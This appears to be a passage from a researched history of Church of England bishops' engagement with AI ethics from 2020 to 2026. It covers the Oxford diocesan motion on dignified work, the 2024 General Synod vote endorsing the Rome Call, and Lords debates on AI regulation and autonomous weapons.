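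The address owed much to Cross, who had written in August that the Church should "welcome any technology that augments human dignity and worth" and resist applications that make people behave more like computers. Croft repeated the first half of this rule in the same words, but said the Church should resist whatever "threatens or replaces human dignity". Both men also drew on the economist Daniel Susskind's warning that "more education" would become less and less effective as a response to automation. This was a change for Croft, who in 2018 had believed that only education could counter the disruption.

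Croft ended by reading out a draft motion, which he said Cross had been working on with him. It would affirm the dignity of purposeful work and endorse the standards of Fairwork, an Oxford University project that assesses gig companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It would also ask FAOC, the Church's theological advisers, what makes work dignified and fair. Croft hoped that the diocese would pass it in February and send it on to the General Synod. The draft, printed in the Diocese of Oxford's *A Presidential Address to the Oxford Diocesan Synod, November 2020* (2020), referred to "new technology" and the "fourth industrial revolution" but did not mention AI by name or the Rome Call, which was then nine months old. Even so, this draft from the Bishop of Oxford's office is recognisable as the forerunner of the motion on work and AI that the General Synod debated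 in 2024.

### The data ethics board and the 2022 debate

Croft served on the CDEI board for three years. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up report of 18 December 2020 gives some idea of the centre's progress by the middle of his term. The committee said it was time to move from deciding what the ethics of AI are to building them into real systems. According to UK Parliament, it wanted the CDEI to publish national standards, with one framework for the ethical development of AI and another for its use by policymakers and businesses. The original committee had asked the CDEI for an AI code in 2018, so peers were still waiting for something very similar. They also asked again for Britain to bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with its partners'.

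Croft continued to make the argument outside the board, and in May 2021 he spoke to the all-party parliamentary group on AI about the government's planned national strategy. In *Keeping ethics at the centre of the national AI Strategy*, Croft (2021) asked ministers to consider whether automated shopping would make people lonelier and how poorer job prospects would affect young people's ambition.

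The Lords did not debate the follow-up report until 25 May 2022. In his speech, Croft went through the five principles of 2018 one by one. He thought the government weakest on the fourth, education, and called for a United Nations treaty to limit killer robots. In his own text of the speech, he also asked for a new Lords inquiry into autonomous weapons. He said the benefits of AI would not be shared fairly without national and international regulation. He still wanted separate rules for each field, as the 2018 committee had, but he now put less trust in voluntary action. After three years on the CDEI board, he told the House that Britain still lacked a robust body to co-ordinate the work.

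Speaking to peers in the Moses Room, Croft joked that there had originally been ten commandments, which the committee had "wisely whittled down". His remark supports the view that the five principles began as his draft.

He also gave the Rome Call "special mention", almost two years before Welby signed it. The minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, promised a white paper on AI governance later that year. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022) records him saying that the government was considering whether it needed a set of cross-cutting principles. The Lords had proposed five such principles to the government four years earlier.

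### The Anglican Communion Science Commission

In the same speech Croft credited Welby with leading the formation of the Anglican Communion Science Commission, a group of scientists, theologians and bishops from around the world. Croft chaired it jointly with Thabo Makgoba, the Archbishop of Cape Town. *Scientists and theologians join forces for new Anglican Communion Science Commission* (2021), Episcopal News Service's reprint of the May 2021 announcement, suggests that several people shared the work. Josiah Idowu-Fearon, the Communion's secretary general, invited the members, and Andrew Briggs, an Oxford professor of nanomaterials, acted as convenor. Welby asked the heads of the other Anglican churches to nominate bishops, and recorded a video in which he said that the Church had long been too cautious about science. He spoke of vaccines, climate change and DNA, and the announcement does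 not mention AI. Even so, because of Croft's tribute, this is the best-documented case in these years of Welby starting something that later took up AI.

The pandemic had delayed the Lambeth Conference until July 2022. In his first keynote speech there, Welby returned to his lions in more definite terms. He now called science and technology a lion that "can be domesticated and made to serve" and climate change one that the nations must kill, according to Church Times' *Lambeth 2022* (2022). He also said that machines were already producing conversations that sounded human, and asked, without answering, at what point people would say that the machines were thinking for themselves and had a soul.

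Welby was clearer about who would benefit. He described one path on which churches that understand science help to spread its gains, and drones warn of natural disasters. On the other, "the path of power and wealth", the rich do as they choose with the new technologies and the poor live with the consequences. He had also feared inequality in 2020, but now he proposed a "fully funded" science network for the whole Communion. The extracts in the Diocese of Oxford's *Science and Faith and the Lambeth Conference* contain no demand for particular laws or limits on AI.

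The conference launched the commission on 6 August with a Call on Science and Faith. A group under Croft had drafted this statement for the bishops to support. Church Times' *Lambeth 2022* (2022) reported that the Call listed "the careless use of new technologies" among the dangers of the coming decade, along with war, famine and disease. Croft introduced it with questions that parishioners might ask a bishop, including one about young people who learn from social media to harm themselves and another about a call centre that was dismissing two-thirds of its staff.

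The bishops at a preparatory seminar had other priorities. Many wanted help answering the charge that faith is irrational, and others asked about farming and clean water. AI later became more prominent in the commission's work. The Anglican Communion now describes it as "a key focus", and lists Richard Cheetham, the former Bishop of Kingston, among the commission's members. Croft was still co-chair in March 2025 but has since given up the post.

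## The General Synod vote, the Rome Call and what followed, 2023 to 2026

The motion on work that Croft had read out to his diocese in November 2020 took more than three years to reach a vote in the General Synod. Oxford gave notice of it in March 2021. In July 2023 it was still contingency business, which Synod takes only if a gap opens in the timetable, according to the Church of England's *Agenda July Group of Sessions 2023* (2023). It was contingency business again in November, and Synod reached it on Saturday 24 February 2024.

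By then ChatGPT had been available for almost 15 months, but Oxford had not updated its text. The version in the Church of England's *Agenda November Group of Sessions 2023* (2023) had the same three parts as Croft's 2020 draft, including the request to FAOC for advice, and still did not name AI.

### Two papers on work

In his background paper for the diocese, Simon Cross argued that new technology threatened to eliminate more jobs than it would replace, and that society had no process for sharing the costs and benefits. According to Church Times' *Bishop warns about the working realities of an AI future* (2024), he cited a forecast that software robots would replace up to 500,000 retail jobs by 2025, and a report on "dark warehouses" in which machines do everything. He also wrote that about 12 per cent of working-age people worldwide had no job opportunity.

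These figures do not establish a net loss of jobs. The retail forecast leaves out any work created elsewhere, and the 12 per cent lack work for many reasons besides automation. Cross made a stronger case about the quality of work, repeating his 2020 argument that Christians should resist technology that makes people behave more like computers.

In June 2023 William Nye, the Synod's Secretary General, wrote a second paper, *The Future of Work*. He warned that generalisations about technological change were "almost sure to be wrong". He preferred to treat AI as a set of tools and to look at how employers used them.

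His example was a care company that might give lonely, housebound people a chatbot to talk to. If managers assume that the chatbot meets a client's social needs, they can shorten the carer's visits. Robots are bad at washing people and bandaging ulcers, so the carer keeps those tasks but loses the conversation, which is the more human part of the job. In 2017 Cheetham had worried about how robot carers would change society's view of old people, and Nye added the harm to the carer. Both harms could occur even if the machine worked well.

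Eight months before the vote, Nye also told Synod to expect a modest response. Synod's 2008 debate on the theology of work had led to six essays in *Crucible*, a journal of Christian social ethics, in early 2011. FAOC and the policy staff were now short of capacity, so he suggested that the staff republish those essays with a new section on technology.

### Welby's amendment

Croft's opening speech was largely about AI. He described companies scraping creative work from the web and putting it into a "black box", where the people who made the work could not prove theft. He also spoke of "ghost work", such as low-paid people in developing countries labelling data for chatbots (Church of England, 2024).

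Welby moved an amendment endorsing the Rome Call, and described science and technology as "a lion that can and must be tamed", an image he had used in 2020 and 2022. Synod accepted the amendment, which is the only clause in the final motion that names AI. The amendment may have been Croft's idea, since he had praised the Rome Call in the Lords in 2022, but accounts of the debate do not mention this.

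| Oxford's text | What Synod added | Who moved the change |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm the dignity and value of purposeful work | "whether paid or unpaid" | Abigail Ogier, Manchester |
| No clause on AI | Endorse the Rome Call | Justin Welby |
| Endorse Fairwork's five principles | Nothing | |
| No clause on the Church as employer | Encourage church bodies to pay at least the living wage | Rebecca Chapman, Southwark |
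| Ask FAOC and MPA for advice on fair work | Advice on the work of women | Alison Coulter, Winchester |
| | Biblical wisdom on work, and economic ideas such as pay ratios and a citizens' income | Andrew Mumby, Southwark |

Nick Baines, the Bishop of Leeds, complained that this was becoming a "Topsy motion", one that kept growing. The final text supports his complaint. Croft resisted Mumby's addition because it was too long, although it included a citizens' income, which was close to an idea he had suggested in 2018. Baines also wanted Synod to be more positive about AI, arguing that people create jobs when they go through change. Welby's amendment partly met this request, because the Rome Call begins by crediting AI with "enormous potential".

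Tim Bull, a canon from St Albans, said that he supported the principle of transparency but was not sure the Rome Call had found the right way to achieve it. He quoted it as requiring that AI systems "must be understandable so that all can know how they work". His wording resembles the summary on the campaign's website, Rome Call's *The call*, under which systems should be "understandable to all". The document that signatories signed is less strict, in that systems should be explainable "in principle" and people should receive information about the logic behind a decision. A bank could meet that standard by telling a customer why its software had refused a loan, even if the customer could not understand how the software worked.

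Marcus Walker, a London priest, accused the Church of "gross hypocrisy". He said that any priest on a stipend who worked more than 50 hours a week earned less than the minimum wage, and that the Church was in no position to lecture other employers. Synod partly answered him by carrying Chapman's amendment, supported by Sarah Mullally, then Bishop of London, which encouraged every parish to pay the living wage. Chapman also wanted an independent review of how a reorganisation of the Church's national offices had affected staff morale. Synod voted this down after Martin Seeley, the bishop leading the reorganisation, said it would duplicate existing work.

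Robert Innes, the Bishop in Europe and chair of FAOC, said that his commission had no "standing army of theologians" with time to spare for new tasks, and that the same reorganisation had cut back the Church's central theological resources. Synod still made the request, passing the motion overwhelmingly on a show of hands after the debate had resumed twice on Monday 26 February.

### What the Rome Call asks of its signatories

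The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, launched the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian innovation ministry signed with it. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) sets out six principles:

1. Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
2. Inclusion: everyone's needs count, so that everyone can benefit.
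3. Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
4. Impartiality: nobody should build bias into AI or act on it.
5. Reliability: systems must work dependably.
6. Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

The Rome Call also asks for new school curricula, for people to know when they are dealing with a machine, and for new regulation of high-risk technologies such as facial recognition. Much of this overlaps with the Lords committee's five principles of 2018, though the Rome Call does not mention weapons, which the fifth principle covered. It also says that technology should support human beings and not gradually replace them, which made it suitable for a motion about work. Croft's ten principles had included a rule on labour to the same effect, but the committee left it out.

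The Rome Call's protection for workers is weak, however. According to the website, signatories ask for AI that does not have profit or "the gradual replacement of people in the workplace" as its sole goal. A company could accept that and still replace its workers if it also had another aim.

The Rome Call also sets no deadlines or penalties, and nobody has the job of checking what signatories do. According to the website, they "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, but in the document the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote them. Fortune (2020) predicted at the launch that critics might find it vague and unenforceable, and noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. Such a pledge can still be useful if people quote it against a company that has signed. The best evidence of this would be a product that a signatory had changed or withdrawn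 because of the Rome Call, but the announcements of the Synod vote and of Welby's signature mentioned none.

Welby signed on 30 April 2024 at the academy's headquarters, while the heads of the Anglican churches were meeting in Rome. The technology company Cisco had signed six days earlier. Rome Call (2024) records that he signed on behalf of the Church of England, so he did not commit the other churches of the Anglican Communion. He said that the advances AI offers "cannot be the sole property of its developers", and that how people understand AI depends largely on how they understand being human.

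The Diocese of Oxford's *Church of England joins Rome's Call for AI Ethics following Synod pledge* (2024) called the signature "the final stage" of the diocese's motion, and said that Welby's amendment had committed the Church to signing. But Synod had voted only to "endorse" the Rome Call. Signing it was Welby's own step, though Synod had clearly authorised it. The signature was also not the final stage, because Synod was still waiting for its theological advice.

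### The answer in *Crucible*

That advice came in October 2025 as a special issue of *Crucible*, about 20 months after the vote and nine months after Welby left office. The Church's Faith and Public Life staff (formerly the MPA team), rather than FAOC, wrote the articles. Will Fremont-Brown, the department's adviser on economics and social welfare, wrote in his editorial, *AI and the Future of Work* (Fremont-Brown, 2025), that the issue was "not intended to address all of those important issues" that Synod had raised.

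Becky Plummer wrote about work as a vocation, starting from the creation story, and warned that AI could worsen in-work poverty and erode the relationships that make work fulfilling. Cross wrote about the gig economy and compared Fairwork's principles with biblical teaching on prompt and fair payment. Kathryn Pritchard responded to Coulter's request for advice on women's work by considering how AI affects the occupations most associated with women and how gaps in data about women carry over into technology.

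The articles were new, so this was more than Nye had proposed, but it was still less than Synod had asked for. The Church's own theological commission, FAOC, had not given its view, and no separate advice from it on the subject has come to light. Cross, who had written the paper supporting the request, also wrote a third of the reply. Innes's warning about capacity was evidently right.

The Rome Call had little visible influence afterwards. Fremont-Brown printed Oxford's original motion in full and summarised the amendments, including those on the living wage, women and biblical wisdom, but left out Welby's.

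### Bishops on AI law and weapons

In the Lords, meanwhile, bishops were asking for more than voluntary principles. On 24 July 2023, in a debate on advanced AI, Croft argued that ethics had to come before risk assessment and regulation. He cited Pope John Paul II, who wrote in 1979 that moral development always seemed to lag behind technology. The government had set up the CDEI to close that gap, but Croft said it had never had an independent legal footing and had "slipped ever further from the centre" of ministers' thinking. He asked the government to commit to the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious risk of harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023), the minister, Viscount Camrose, tried to reassure him that the government still worked with the CDEI.

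John Inge, the Bishop of Worcester, went further on 22 March 2024, between the Synod vote and Welby's signing, by supporting Lord Holmes of Richmond's private member's bill to create an AI authority. Inge welcomed the five principles in the government's 2023 white paper, but said they needed to be backed by legal powers and fines for companies that deliberately flouted them. In Church in Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), he called the voluntary code the government relied on "surely inadequate", because the large technology companies had repeatedly put profit before their users' safety.

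Inge's argument applies equally to the Rome Call, which depends on the same companies' good will. His position was consistent with Welby's, since the Rome Call includes a request for new regulation. But Inge asked Parliament for legal compulsion, which the Rome Call lacks and the Lords committee had declined to recommend in 2018.

Christopher Cocksworth, then Bishop of Coventry, sat on the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. He had left Coventry by the time the Lords debated it on 19 April 2024, and Helen-Ann Hartley, the Bishop of Newcastle, spoke from the bishops' benches.

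Hartley based her speech on just war theory, the Christian tradition for judging whether a war is justified and whether soldiers fight it justly. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid harm out of proportion to the attack's purpose. She feared that commanders would shift these judgments to "a system that has no moral capacity and too much opacity". She cited a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets by their "apparent links" to an enemy, and quoted an intelligence officer who said that the machine's coldness had made the work easier. She wanted a human to answer for each action. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement* (2024) also records that she accepted such weapons might reduce civilian deaths. Unlike Croft in 2022, she did not ask for a treaty to limit them.

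The bishops drew on some of the same staff work. Cross briefs all 26 Lords Spiritual on digital policy, according to the Politecnico di Torino, where he was due to speak. He probably helped with at least one of these speeches, but only Croft credited him by name.

### How far away was general AI?

Croft's views on AI had changed over the years he had been speaking about it. In November 2018 he had described general AI as "a generation away and probably more". At that time, according to the text on his blog, he wanted the state "not necessarily to regulate but to benchmark and encourage good practice".

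On 10 June 2023 he told his diocesan synod in some detail about a recent warning from leading figures in the industry that AI could lead to human extinction. But he added that an autonomous general AI was "probably decades away", and that talk of the Terminator could distract people from nearer dangers such as the police use of facial recognition, according to the Diocese of Oxford. The forecast had barely changed since 2018, as a generation from then and two decades from 2023 both come to the early 2040s.

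The real change came in Croft's last speech in the Lords, in July 2026, when he spoke of a "race to artificial general intelligence" but gave no date for its arrival. He said every piece of scenario planning he had read identified "growing existential risk". He used the term to cover more than extinction, including threats to mental health, truth and patterns of work.

In 2018 he had been content with a code of good practice, but he now wanted governments to slow the acceleration. Only they could do this, he argued in the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*, by asserting their sovereignty and acting together. He said that commercial pressure was driving the acceleration and that it was not inevitable, and he asked ministers what they were doing to build a coalition to slow it.

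### Two archbishops in the Lords

Welby left much less evidence of how his views developed after he signed the Rome Call. On 2 October 2024 Parliament published a long interview with him by the Lord Speaker, Lord McFall. In it Welby mentioned AI once, as an example of a subject on which the House of Lords always has a world expert. He did not mention it when he listed the great threats facing young people. He named inequality, war and migration, and said that war stops action on climate change. UK Parliament's *Archbishop of Canterbury* (2024) is only modest evidence of his priorities, since McFall chose the topics and asked mostly about Welby's life and the Church, though he did ask about the future of the young.

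Sarah Mullally, Welby's successor, made AI the subject of the first Lords debate she led as archbishop, on 5 June 2026. Pope Leo had recently published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a major teaching letter that also warned about AI. According to Church Times' *Leader comment* (2026), the timing helped her speech get noticed.

Mullally, a former nurse, organised the speech around what it means to be human, what gives life purpose, and what truth is. She said AI was making childbirth safer, but did not think a machine should replace the person who sits at a bedside to give bad news. She cited Durham University research on chatbots that act out rape and child abuse with few safeguards. On truth, she feared cynicism more than gullibility, because people who can no longer trust what they see online may end up believing nothing and then stop trusting one another.

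She called existing regulation of the abusive chatbots "wholly inadequate", but proposed no law, regulator or treaty. She appealed mainly to character, wanting everyone from parents to the owners of AI companies to make decisions "sacrificially", in the service of others (Archbishop of Canterbury, 2026). Croft, who also spoke, concentrated on routes into work for British workers. Seven weeks later he called for governments to slow AI down, a much more specific proposal than hers.

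No Lords debate on AI led by Welby has come to light. The closest was his December 2017 debate on education, in which he made no proposal about AI. He gave his farewell speech on 5 December 2024 in a debate on housing (Church in Parliament, *Archbishop of Canterbury makes valedictory speech*, 2024). AI was an easier subject for Mullally to raise, since more than half of British adults were using generative AI by the time she spoke, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). But Welby remained in office for two years after the release of ChatGPT and could have raised AI in the archbishop's customary December debate.
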